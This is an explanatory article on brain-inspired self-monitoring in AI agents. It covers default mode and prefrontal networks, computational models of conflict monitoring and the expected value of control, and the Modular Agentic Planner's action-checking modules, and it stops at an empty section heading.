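# Brain-inspired self-monitoring in AI agents: modules modelled on the default mode network and the prefrontal cortex

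## What the brain's default mode and prefrontal networks do, and what engineers take from them

In brain-inspired self-monitoring, one part of an artificial agent does a task while another part tracks its progress. An agent is a system that chooses actions step by step towards a goal. A language-model agent chooses each action using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Some researchers model the monitoring part on two areas of the human brain, the default mode network (DMN) and the prefrontal cortex (PFC). The DMN is a set of regions that are more active during rest, recollection, imagination and thought about oneself than during most tasks that require attention to the outside world. The PFC is the front part of the frontal lobes and is central to holding goals, planning and overriding habits.

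A self-monitoring module would help when an agent keeps repeating a mistake. Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to install software. The model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it, and the computer returns an error because a folder does not exist. The program adds the error to the record of the run and prompts the model for the next step. The model writes the same command again, and ten steps later the record holds ten copies of the same error. The model receives that record each time and may well try something else, but no part of the agent is assigned to compare a new step with earlier ones, so the loop ends only if the model happens to produce something different.

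Engineers can add a module to do that job. A module is a part of the agent with its own input, output and function, and it may be a separate neural network or only a separate prompt to the same LLM. A monitor is a module that judges how the agent is doing but does not act on the world. A gate lets a proposed action or piece of information through, or blocks it. In the installation example, a monitor would take in the last few commands with their results and return "no progress", and a gate could then block the eleventh attempt. Some monitors use only the agent's text, while others rely on a probe, a small classifier that engineers train to read a property from the model's internal activations.

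A simpler option is to add no extra part and ask the model to revise its own answer without outside information about whether it was right (self-correction without feedback). A monitor usually adds computation, which may by itself explain any improvement. A fair test therefore includes a matched control, a comparison system with the same number of parameters or amount of computation but no monitor.

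### Object level and meta level

Metacognition means judging and regulating one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990) developed a framework for it in *Metamemory* while studying how people manage their own memory, and it fits artificial agents with little change. The framework has an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which observes and adjusts the object level. The meta level must contain a model of the object level, a requirement Nelson and Narens took from Conant and Ashby, who argued in 1970 that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process from its present state to a goal. The counterpart in an agent is a self-model, a learned prediction or description of the agent's own internal state or behaviour.

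Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and it updates the meta level's model. Control is the flow down, and it starts, continues, or stops an action, or changes the process that produces it. Nelson and Narens compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairmen who discuss each other's departments do not fit the scheme, because neither is above the other.

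Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well each item must be learnt, studies an item, judges how well they have learnt it, and compares that judgement with the target. If the judgement falls short, the student picks a strategy and studies more; if it reaches the target, the student moves on. How well this loop works depends on how accurate the judgement is. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people who were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly recalled 49% on the later test. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, which are useful but need checking against performance. The same caution applies to an LLM's statement that it is confident.

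Monitoring and control can also exist separately. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that acts without any feedback. An agent can have either defect. It has monitoring without control if its monitor writes "repeated command" to a log that no other part reads, and control without monitoring if a rule ends every run after twenty steps, however well the run is going.

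Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tried to measure the split in LLMs. The test has 524 items and went to 20 models. After each answer in its five main tasks the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer, and the main score is

Δ = P(withdraw | answer wrong) − P(withdraw | answer right).

A score near zero means that withdrawal is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong. Eight models scored 15 percentage points or more. Five others kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads these five as cases of monitoring without control, but a model with no usable information about its errors would behave the same way, and the test cannot distinguish the two because it records only the final decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 39.4 points, yet when it could ask for a hint before answering, it answered directly on 98.6% of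 items. It had little to gain by asking, since a hint halved the available credit and the model scored 0.91 on that task, so this result does not necessarily show good hindsight without forward planning. Each model took the battery only once.

### The default mode network

Brain imaging researchers usually scan people during a task and during a control state, then look for regions that are more active during the task. They also kept finding regions that were less active during tasks, even when the control state was lying quietly with closed eyes. These regions were much the same whatever the task. In 1997, Shulman and others mapped them by pooling nine studies of 132 people. The studies used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer.

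One possible explanation was that people with nothing to do in a scanner are still doing something, and that the regions are active because of it. Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, tested this using the oxygen extraction fraction, which does not depend on comparing a task with rest. The fraction is the share of the oxygen delivered by the blood that a region uses. It falls when activity rises, because blood flow increases more than oxygen use, and it rises when activity drops. They took the average across the brain as the baseline, so a region with a fraction below the average counts as active at rest, and a region above it counts as deactivated.

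They applied the measure to two groups of 19 healthy adults, all awake with their eyes closed. None of the regions differed significantly from the average in either group, and the regional values in the two groups agreed closely (r = 0.89). Elsewhere in the brain, the only significant departures from the average were increases, almost all in visual areas. So the regions were at baseline during rest, and their activity fell below that baseline during tasks. Raichle and colleagues proposed that these regions support an organised default mode that the brain suspends during goal-directed work.

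The argument depends on accepting the brain's average as a baseline, and on failing to find a difference in fairly small groups. In one frontal region, the fraction in the first group was about 11% below the average (p = 0.004), which narrowly missed the corrected threshold, and it was low in the second group too. Later work gave the proposal firmer support from a different kind of evidence. Greicius, Krasnow and colleagues (2002), in *Functional connectivity in the resting brain*, asked whether the regions form a network at rest. Dosenbach, Raichle and Gordon, in their review *The brain's action-mode network*, count this study among the earliest to show that they do, based on activity that rises and falls together in resting scans.

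In *Rest*, a primer for the Society for Neuroscience, Galinato (2022) lists the main regions of the DMN as the ventromedial and dorsomedial PFC (the lower and upper parts of its inner surface), the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, the lateral parietal cortex and the precuneus, which lies on the midline towards the back. Parts of the PFC therefore belong to the DMN. An engineer who contrasts an "artificial DMN" with an "artificial PFC" is contrasting two groups of functions, and "artificial PFC" has to refer mainly to the outer, lateral part of the PFC.

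The network's dorsomedial PFC becomes more active when people daydream or think about themselves in the past, present or future. The regions at the back of the network become more active when people recall particular experiences, and connect to the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. Menon (2023), in *20 years of the default mode network*, adds language and thinking about other people to these functions, and argues that the DMN integrates memory, language and meaning and broadcasts the result. Galinato, however, describes the DMN's exact role as unclear.

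The DMN's role in mind-wandering is less settled. According to *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, early imaging studies found the DMN active when people's thoughts drifted from a task, and people with damage in the network report less drifting. The paper adds that researchers now think the DMN also takes part in some task-related thinking.

### Prefrontal cortex, errors and confidence

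The lateral PFC works with the posterior parietal cortex in what neuroscientists call the central-executive network. *A critical role for the right fronto-insular cortex* (Sridharan, Levitin and Menon, 2008) describes this network as keeping information active in working memory, manipulating it, and supporting judgement and decisions in pursuit of a goal. The counterpart in an AI agent would be the part that holds the plan and checks proposed steps against it.

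Another region, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) on the brain's midline, responds to errors and to competition between responses. Researchers have built formal models of conflict monitoring, which means detecting that incompatible responses are active at once and signalling that more control is needed. For example, when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, reading the word and naming the colour lead to different answers.

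Dosenbach and colleagues place the dorsal (upper) ACC in what they call the action-mode network. This network is active when a person starts a task, maintains a goal over time, or receives feedback such as an error or physical pain. Patients with damage to it can carry out an activity when told to, but do not start one on their own. Electrical stimulation of its cingulate part produces a feeling of determination to carry on despite difficulty. These findings suggest that the region is involved in driving action as much as in monitoring it. Dosenbach and colleagues also warn against matching psychological terms to brain areas one for one. Studies have found signals for conflict, error, arousal, movement and pain in the same places, and psychologists' categories may not match how the brain is organised.

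Another function, judging one's own accuracy, seems to depend on the frontopolar cortex, the foremost part of the PFC, which many papers call the anterior PFC. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients with damage there to 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program made the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone at about 65% correct. Participants also took a memory test in which they picked the word they had studied from a pair and rated their confidence in the same way.

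The score for confidence was the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well a person tells the two options apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would account for the person's confidence ratings if the person made full use of the same evidence when giving them. A ratio of 1 means confidence tracks right and wrong answers as well as task performance allows, and a ratio of 0 means it does not track them at all.

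| Group | Dot task, % correct | Dot task, meta-d′/d′ | Memory task, meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior PFC damage (7) | 65.9 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 65.6 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19) | 64.6 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

Patients with anterior PFC damage picked the right circle as often as anyone else but were much worse at knowing when they were right. There were only seven of these patients, their lesions varied greatly in size, and their average IQ was 96, against 112 in the healthy group. The IQ difference may not explain the result, because the patients with temporal damage had IQs that did not differ reliably from those of the PFC group, yet their confidence was nearly normal.

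*Relating introspective accuracy to individual differences in brain structure* reports that healthy people with more grey matter in the anterior PFC judge their own perceptual decisions better, although this correlation cannot establish which comes first. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* argues that the region cannot do this alone, because it relies on information about difficulty and preference that other areas probably hold. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, suggest that judgements about past answers depend on the lateral PFC, while judgements about future ones may depend on the medial PFC.

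The patients' intact judgements about their memory are the biggest difficulty for anyone who wants to copy "the brain's monitor". Fleming and colleagues conclude that confidence in perception and confidence in memory rely on different tissue. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) complicates that conclusion by tying monkeys' judgements about memory to a prefrontal area as well, but the area is a different one, so the finding still doesn't support a single monitor. Engineers can be encouraged that performance and self-assessment fail separately, since this means the two can be separate parts. But a monitor that works for one kind of task may be of little use for another.

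### Switching between networks

In Menon's 2011 triple-network model, a salience network determines whether the inward-directed DMN or the task-focused central-executive network is active. According to the summary in *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, the salience network detects important events inside and outside the body, allocates attention to them, and starts the switch between the other two networks. The salience network's hubs are the ACC and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe.

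Much of the evidence for the switch comes from the 2008 study by Sridharan and colleagues, which used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a method that tracks oxygen in the blood. In their first experiment, 18 people listened to classical symphonies. When one movement gave way to the next, the executive and salience networks became more active and the DMN became less active. The right fronto-insular cortex, part of the salience network, started to respond before any region they measured in the other two networks.

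Sridharan and colleagues then applied Granger causality analysis. Region A "Granger-causes" region B if A's past activity helps predict B's present activity better than B's own past does alone. The right fronto-insular cortex sent out more of this influence than it received, and its net outflow was higher than that of every region in the other two networks. The pattern also appeared when people had to spot rare visual events and when they were at rest, although in the visual task the net outflow was reliably higher than that of only one region, the dorsolateral PFC.

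The method is too weak to establish the "critical role" in the title. Sridharan and colleagues did not disable the region to see whether switching stopped, and they state that they use "causal" in this statistical sense. Blood flow is also an indirect signal, so a region whose vessels respond quickly could appear to lead the others, though they argue that this does not explain their result. Researchers also disagree about the network's boundaries. Summaries of Menon's model count the dorsal ACC as a hub of the salience network, whereas Dosenbach and colleagues assign it to the action-mode network and place the salience network beside it. The model's attraction for agent design is its layout, with one part for the task, one for reflection, and a small switch that selects which one runs.

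### Where the analogy fits badly

Error signals in the brain centre on the anterior cingulate cortex and the networks around it, not on the default mode network (DMN). Among these is the action-mode network, whose activity runs most strongly opposite to that of the DMN. The DMN is best known for its role in thinking about oneself, which sounds similar to self-monitoring, but the brain's arrangement gives no support for expecting a module modelled on the DMN to catch an agent's mistakes.

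High DMN activity during a task can even accompany poor performance. In *The neural bases of momentary lapses in attention* (2006), Weissman and colleagues related brain activity to response time trial by trial, using slow responses as the sign of a lapse. Lapses began with reduced activity in the ACC and the right PFC before the stimulus appeared. After it appeared, DMN activity fell less than usual and the sensory response was weaker. Stronger activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus and the right temporal-parietal junction was followed by better performance on the next trial. In *Distinct neural correlates for attention lapses in patients with schizophrenia* (2015), Phillips, Salo and Carter also found DMN activation during lapses in healthy people. In patients with schizophrenia, lapses were instead accompanied by reduced activity in frontal and parietal control regions.

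DMN activity does not always accompany lapses of attention. Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues (2017) found that it was associated with better performance in a task that required people to stay attentive for long periods (*Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task*). This result makes it hard to maintain that the DMN is merely a source of distraction, but it does not show that the network detects errors.

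An "artificial DMN" copies reflection and simulation, while an "artificial PFC" copies checking and control. In the case of the agent stuck on its installation command, a DMN-like module would have reviewed the failed run while the agent was idle, and perhaps stored a lesson or simulated another approach, but it would not have blocked the eleventh attempt. That would have required an ACC-like monitor to detect the repeated error and PFC-like control to change the plan.

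Defenders of these designs can reply that an engineer may borrow a function without copying the anatomy, so a designer can combine reflection and error checking in one module even if that crosses the borders between brain networks. The history of the subject supports this reply. Nelson and Narens took the terms "object level" and "meta level" from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap, who had used them for talk about mathematics and about language, and their framework works without reference to any brain region. Cacioli's test applies the framework to LLMs, also without reference to brain regions.

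The reply is sound, but if the anatomy is optional, the brain's success is no longer evidence that a particular module will work. Engineers have to show that a module named after the PFC works better than an ordinary checker that does the same job. The brain then gives them only a list of functions worth trying to build.

| Brain function | Main regions | Kind of module it has inspired |
|---|---|---|
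| Recollection, imagined futures, thought about oneself | DMN | Reflection module that reviews past runs or simulates possible ones |
| Holding goals and planning | Lateral PFC with posterior parietal cortex | Planner that keeps the goal and breaks it into steps |
| Overriding habits | PFC | Gate that blocks an unsuitable action |
| Detecting errors and conflict | ACC | Monitor that flags failed steps or competing actions |
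| Judging one's own accuracy | Frontopolar cortex with dorsolateral PFC | Confidence estimator |
| Switching between inward and outward attention | Salience network | Switch that chooses between acting and reflecting |

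## Computational models of prefrontal monitoring and control

Computational models of the PFC and the ACC are mostly definite enough to program. They specify what a monitor of errors and conflict would take in, what it would calculate, and what effect the result would have. Most of their builders wanted to explain human reaction times and brain scans, so a good fit to those data is evidence about people but only suggestive about agents.

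### Conflict between responses

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) argued in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that existing theories described what control does once it is under way, but not what starts it. This left control as a homunculus, an unexplained little person in the head who knows when to step in. They proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) measures conflict between responses, and that control strengthens when that conflict is high.

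They worked with small neural networks in which each unit has an activation, and units for incompatible responses inhibit each other through negative connection weights. Conflict is high when such units are active together. The measure is the "energy" that Hopfield defined for neural networks in 1982:

conflict = −Σ a_i a_j w_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of two competing units, w_ij is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all competing pairs.

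In a Stroop task, a person might see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink colour. In the model, one unit represents the answer "green" and another represents "red", and they inhibit each other with a weight of −1. With close attention to the ink, the activations might be 0.9 for "green" and 0.1 for "red", which gives a conflict of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With weaker attention, they might be 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.30. "Green" is more active in both cases, but only slightly in the second. If only one unit is active, conflict is zero. Botvinick and colleagues count each pair in both orders, which doubles the two conflict values.

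The result then sets the strength of control, C, on the next trial:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

E is the conflict on trial t, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the previous level of control carries over, and α and β are scaling constants. Suppose the level of control, C, is 0.50, with λ = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0. A trial with a conflict of 0.30 would raise C to 0.55, while a trial with a conflict of 0.09 would instead lower it to 0.34. Control therefore falls when a task goes smoothly and rises when it does not. In the Stroop model, C feeds a unit for the task "name the colour", which strengthens the path from ink colour to answer.

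To test the measure, Botvinick and colleagues took published models of three tasks and added a unit that computed conflict. In the Stroop model, conflict was highest when the word named a different colour from its ink, and scans show the most ACC activity in the same condition. In a model of word completion, the letters FI activated FISH, FIND and FIRE together and produced more conflict than a complete word did. Scans also show more ACC activity when people complete words than when they read them.

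The third model simulates errors in the flanker task, in which people see a row of letters such as SSHSS and respond to the middle one. Random noise in the model sometimes pushes the wrong response over the threshold. The model continues to process the letters, so the right response becomes active just after the wrong one is made, and conflict peaks. Electrodes on the scalp record a brain signal with similar timing, which peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin a mistaken response. A monitor can therefore detect an error without access to the correct answer.

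A conflict monitor can detect an error only while a competing response is active. In one experiment that Botvinick and colleagues cite, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors produced no conflict signal, probably because the competition was over by then. The same problem would arise with an LLM that is confidently wrong, because almost nothing would compete with the wrong answer.

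With the update rule switched on, the models also reproduced changes in behaviour from trial to trial. Flanking letters distract people less just after a trial on which the letters pointed to the wrong response. The Stroop effect shrinks when conflicting words become more common. After a mistake, people slow down and make fewer errors. The modellers chose λ, α and β separately for each task to get a close fit, but they report that the general pattern did not depend on exact values. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, Kerns, Cohen and colleagues found that conflict-related activity in the ACC during a Stroop task predicted greater PFC activity afterwards, which supports the link between monitor and controller.

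The measured conflict adjusts how strong control is, but does not determine where to direct it. Botvinick and colleagues fixed the target in advance, assuming that people get it from the task instructions. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) showed that this is a problem even in the Stroop task. If some words in a list usually appear in a conflicting colour and others usually appear in the colour they name, people have less interference from the first group, even though the two groups are mixed together. A single setting carried over from the previous trial cannot produce this effect, because it is in place before the next word appears. Blais and colleagues built a variant in which control works on individual items. An AI agent with one general caution setting would have the same limitation if only one of its tools were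 unreliable.

Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had used conflict as a trigger before anyone linked it to the ACC. In Soar, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, an impasse between incompatible rules starts a new round of problem solving. In 1992 Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, its output was a single bell-shaped bump over the possible steering directions. At a fork the output no longer fitted that shape, which signalled that the network needed outside guidance. The term "conflict monitoring" has since been used more broadly. In the Modular Agentic Planner, an LLM agent with modules named after prefrontal functions, it means checking a proposed action against the rules of the task, which is a different calculation from the one above.

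### The expected value of control

More control usually improves performance, but it takes effort, and a conflict reading alone cannot settle whether the improvement is worth it. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat control as an investment. A control signal has an identity, meaning the task or process it supports, and an intensity. Its expected value (EVC) in a given state is

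EVC(signal, state) = Σ_i Pr(outcome_i | signal, state) × Value(outcome_i) − Cost(signal)

The value of an outcome is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of control (EVC) of the best signal available afterwards, so the calculation can include rewards several steps ahead. The system then picks the signal with the highest EVC. In this model, conflict is one of several sources of evidence about the current state, along with errors, delays, pain and outside cues.

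The table shows an invented case in which a correct answer earns a reward, an error earns nothing, and later steps do not matter.

| Control intensity | Chance of being correct | Cost | EVC with a reward of 10 | EVC with a reward of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| High | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 23 |

Medium control is best for the small reward and high control for the large one, although the task is no harder. A pure conflict monitor would treat the two cases the same.

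The cost term is based on behavioural studies showing that people avoid tasks that demand control and will, within limits, put off a goal or give up a reward to avoid them. Shenhav and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Kouneiher and others in which activity in the dorsal ACC rose with both the money at stake and the difficulty of the trial. In the theory, the dorsal ACC monitors the situation and chooses the control signal, and the lateral PFC carries out that choice.

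Some of the most direct evidence comes from patients awaiting surgery on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Sheth et al. (2012) recorded from single ACC neurons while the patients did a Stroop-like task, and the neurons fired more when conflict was higher. Before surgery, the patients handled a conflicting trial better when it followed another conflicting trial. This adjustment disappeared after surgery, which suggests that the ACC does more than reflect control exerted elsewhere.

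In the recordings, neurons fired most on the second of two conflicting trials in a row, when control should already be strong. Earlier fMRI studies had instead found the most activity when a conflicting trial followed an easy one. Shenhav and colleagues suggest that fMRI detected monitoring while the recordings detected the chosen control signal, but they don't explain why the methods would differ in this way. Because their theory can accommodate both results, it is hard to test with either.

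EVC also specifies what to maximise but not how to estimate the quantities involved. *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy* notes that how the brain computes these control signals is an open question. In an LLM agent, the cost is easy to measure in tokens, seconds or money. The probabilities are hard to estimate because the agent must know how likely it is to succeed with and without extra effort.

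### Gates for memory, and arbitration between habit and planning

A controller also has to keep its goal despite distractions, but change it when circumstances require. O'Reilly and Frank's 2006 model handles this with gates. Each group of prefrontal units holds an item in working memory, and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, open or close a gate to each group. An item stays in memory until its gate opens and a new item replaces it.

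Their main test task is a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the target is an A followed by an X; if it was 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. Memory must therefore hold the digit across many letters but each letter only until the next one, so a single rule for updating it would fail. The gates learn from signals modelled on dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries information about expected reward. According to *Cognitive Control* (The Brains Blog, 2021), the system learns to let in a piece of context when doing so is expected to lead to a wanted outcome.

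O'Reilly and Frank reported that their model compared well with standard neural networks on such tasks. However, learned memory gates had been available to engineers since 1997 in the long short-term memory network. Such a gate controls what enters memory but does not measure how well the task is going, so it is closer to control than to monitoring.

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan modelled the choice between acting from habit and planning. The habit system stores a learned value for each action, so it responds quickly but adapts slowly. The planning system uses a model of the world to work out where each action leads. It adapts at once when the world changes, but long chains of reasoning introduce errors. Each system estimates its own uncertainty, and the less uncertain one determines the action.

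The model explains a well-known result in rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press less if the experimenter makes the food unappealing, but a rat trained for much longer may keep pressing. In the model, planning is more reliable early in training because the habit values are based on little experience. With long training, the habit values become reliable enough to control the rat's behaviour.

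In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty looked for such an arbitrator in people. They estimated the reliability of planning from errors in predicting the next situation, and that of habit from errors in predicting reward. In fMRI scans, activity in the lower lateral PFC and the frontopolar cortex tracked both reliabilities and the comparison between them. Fleming and colleagues also linked the frontopolar cortex to judging one's own accuracy.

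Researchers dispute whether the brain is divided into two such controllers. *Motivational control of habits* reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward makes people work harder for that reward. Supporters of a separate habit system had argued that the effect persists even when the reward loses its value. In a later experiment, however, the symbol associated with a currency participants had been earning stopped affecting their behaviour once they learned that a financial crash had made the currency worthless. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* suggests that EVC could explain how people control habits in such experiments. The dispute matters less to an engineer whose agent contains a fast policy and a slow planner, because comparing their track records is useful whether or not the brain does it.

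### Paired models and the responsibility signal

Arbitration is harder among dozens of modules than between two controllers. In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) propose that many modules can be selected among by a network in the PFC, which they call the cognitive reality monitoring network.

Each module contains a pair of models that run in opposite directions. In vision, an inverse model goes from an image to a description of the scene, such as "a cup on a table", and a generative model goes from the description to the image it should produce. Their results agree if both models are accurate and suit the situation, and any gap between them is the mismatch. For movement, the mismatch is the gap between the module's target state and the state it predicts. During an eye-movement task, a module for moving the feet should show a large mismatch.

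Kawato and Cortese combine the mismatch with δ, the difference between the reward a module predicts and the reward that arrives. The result is the module's "cognitive prediction error", e:

e² = mismatch² + wδ²

The constant w sets how much reward counts. The network converts the errors into shares that add up to 1:

L_i = exp(−e_i²/σ²) / Σ_j exp(−e_j²/σ²)

At the lower levels of the hierarchy, this share is the module's responsibility signal. At the higher levels, the network multiplies this share by a learned estimate of which modules suit the situation, based only on abstract representations. Modules with high responsibility influence perception and action more and learn more from the result.

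Suppose three modules have values of e²/σ² of 0.1, 2 and 3. Their shares are about 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05, so the first module dominates. The network also computes the entropy of the responsibility signals λ_i,

S = −Σ λ_i ln λ_i

which measures how evenly responsibility is spread. It is 0.55 here, and would be 1.10 if the shares were equal. In the theory, low entropy goes with conscious awareness of what the leading module represents, and high entropy means that no module suits the situation.

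The formula for the shares does not support that last reading, because it depends only on the differences between the errors. Errors of 10.1, 12 and 13 give exactly the same shares and entropy, even though all three modules now fit badly. Three equally good modules would give the highest possible entropy. An engineer who wanted an alarm for when no module fits well would also have to keep the raw errors.

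The scheme's advantage is that each module can check itself locally. Earlier systems of this type chose modules by comparing their output with a correct answer or with the state of the outside world, which Kawato and Cortese argue is impractical in a brain with many levels. However, two models can agree and both be wrong. The reward term gives some protection, but only where rewards arrive often enough to expose the mistake.

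The human data come from a 2020 experiment by Cortese, Lau and Kawato. People chose between two actions, and the better choice depended on a pattern in their brain activity, which a computer read from about 200 small regions of an fMRI scan. Nobody told them this, yet they learned to pick the better action within several hundred trials. Those whose confidence best matched their accuracy in a perceptual judgement earned more. When people were more confident, they tended to choose better and the rewards were closer to what they expected.

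Kawato and Cortese argue that their scheme is compatible with these findings, but they had not simulated it and planned to begin with a simplified version. Their 2021 paper therefore offers no evidence that the scheme reproduces the results or improves an artificial agent. The scheme places the metacognitive monitor in the PFC and does not yet explicitly include the DMN. They hypothesize that the DMN has a different role, learning from simulated experience while task-focused networks learn from current experience. Reinforcement-learning accounts of the DMN develop this idea further.

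### Which signal to build

A designer of an artificial anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) has to decide what it should compute, but neuroscientists disagree about what the real one computes. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, describe a growing number of models, from early ones that covered a narrow set of findings to later ones about effort. Single-neuron recordings have not settled the question. *Anterior cingulate is a source of valence-specific information about value and uncertainty* lists four competing views, in which the neurons rank outcomes by value, respond mainly to punishment and threat, direct attention to performance and errors, or process uncertainty.

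In the main alternative to EVC, the ACC predicts the outcomes of actions and signals prediction error, the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. Surprise is the size of that difference, regardless of direction. Models of this kind can explain responses to errors and many of the findings about conflict.

An experiment led by Vassena tested the two theories against each other. People in a scanner chose quickly between options of different value. ACC activity followed a W shape: it was high when the options were almost equal in value, lower when they differed moderately, and high again when they differed a lot. A prediction-error model produced the same pattern, and Vassena's team concluded that they didn't need to assume a separate mechanism for optimising control.

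*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (January 2026) challenges that conclusion. It argues that the experiment gave poor support for the particular control mechanism Vassena's team tested, so the brain activity predicted from that mechanism is a poor test of control theories in general. An earlier version of the critique, *Phantom controllers*, points out that the mechanism requires people to know how close two options are in value before they have worked out which is better, which would leave them little to decide. Control models usually rely instead on signals that arise during the decision, such as uncertainty or conflict.

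In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) try to combine the rival theories. Their model learns how much control, or "boost", to apply by weighing the gain in performance against a built-in penalty, and it uses surprise to learn. In simulations of the fast-choice task, the model produced the W-shaped pattern by adding expected value, which is highest when the options differ greatly, to boost, which is highest when they are close. In a memory task with one, four, six or eight words, boost rose with the number of words, as ACC activity does in people. The model's surprise signal did not rise, which counts against a theory based on surprise alone.

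The model's core settings were the same in every task, which counts in its favour. But its developers tested it on already published results, some of them from Vassena's own experiment, and they attached a different task-specific module for memory than for choice. In the fast-choice task, the model also relies on a version of the mechanism that *Phantom controllers* criticises, because it speeds up decisions most when the options are close in value. The results show that one system could produce the different findings, but they do not establish that the ACC works this way.

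The candidate signals miss different problems, as the agent that keeps repeating a failed installation command shows. Suppose the LLM gives that command a probability of 0.95 at every step and its nearest alternative 0.05. Treating these probabilities as the activations of two units connected by a weight of −1 gives a conflict of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an even split, so the conflict signal would stay low through all ten failures.

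A surprise monitor would react strongly to the first failure in a loop, but its signal would fade as the agent learned to expect the error, even while the loop continued. If the agent puts the chance of success at 0.9, the first failure gives a surprise of 0.9. If it then halves its estimate after each failure, the next readings are 0.45 and 0.225, and the tenth is below 0.002. An engineer could compensate for the fading signal by adding up the surprises or by having the first one trigger a change of plan.

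A monitor based on EVC would use the falling estimate directly. Once the chance of success is near zero, another attempt is worth less than the effort it takes, and a different approach has the higher value. Designers want this behaviour, but it depends on an accurate estimate. If the agent still puts its chance of success at 0.9 after ten failures, the same calculation will lead to an eleventh attempt.

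## Checking each proposed action before it is taken

A monitor can check each action an agent proposes and reject the bad ones before they take effect. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built an agent that does this, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), mostly out of OpenAI's GPT-4. They built on earlier work by Momennejad and others, which found that LLMs planning a route through a building described in text often used doors that did not exist, yet could identify those routes as impossible when asked about them separately. Asking the model to check every step might therefore prevent errors that it can recognise but does not catch while planning.

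### The six modules

Every module in MAP is the same LLM with a different prompt. The prompt describes the module's job and usually includes two or three worked examples.

- The TaskDecomposer takes the current state and the goal and returns subgoals. In these experiments it returned only one.
- The Actor takes the state and the subgoal and proposes two different actions.
- The Monitor judges whether a proposed action is valid, and gives reasons if it is not.
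- The Predictor takes a state and an action and returns the state that would follow.
- The Evaluator estimates how many steps remain between a predicted state and the goal.
- The Orchestrator decides whether the current state matches the subgoal or the final goal.

Each step of the plan begins with a loop in which the Actor proposes actions and the Monitor checks them. MAP stores valid proposals and returns invalid ones to the Actor with the Monitor's reasons, and the Actor proposes again. The loop ends when MAP has stored two different valid actions, or after ten exchanges. If it has only one valid action by then, it continues with that one. If it has none, it uses the Actor's last proposal even though the Monitor rejected it, so an illegal action can in principle pass the check.

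MAP then looks ahead. The Predictor works out where each of the two actions leads, and the Actor and Monitor find two more actions from each of those states, which gives up to four end states. The Evaluator scores these, and each first action a receives the score of the best end state it can lead to:

value(a) = max over a′ of V(state after a and then a′)

V is higher when fewer steps remain. MAP adds the action with the higher value to its plan, or picks at random if the two values are equal. The Orchestrator then compares the new state with the subgoal. Once they match, MAP moves on to the final goal, and it outputs the whole plan when it reaches that goal. It also stops if the plan becomes too long, for example at ten moves in a puzzle that needs at most seven. MAP does all of this before the agent acts on anything outside itself, using the Predictor's output in place of the real environment.

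Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the ACC, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the PFC just above the eyes), and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior PFC. They also had practical reasons for including the Monitor and the Orchestrator, which have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. They added the Monitor because LLMs tend to break the rules of a task, and the Orchestrator because MAP had to determine for itself when it had finished.

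### An illegal move and its replacement

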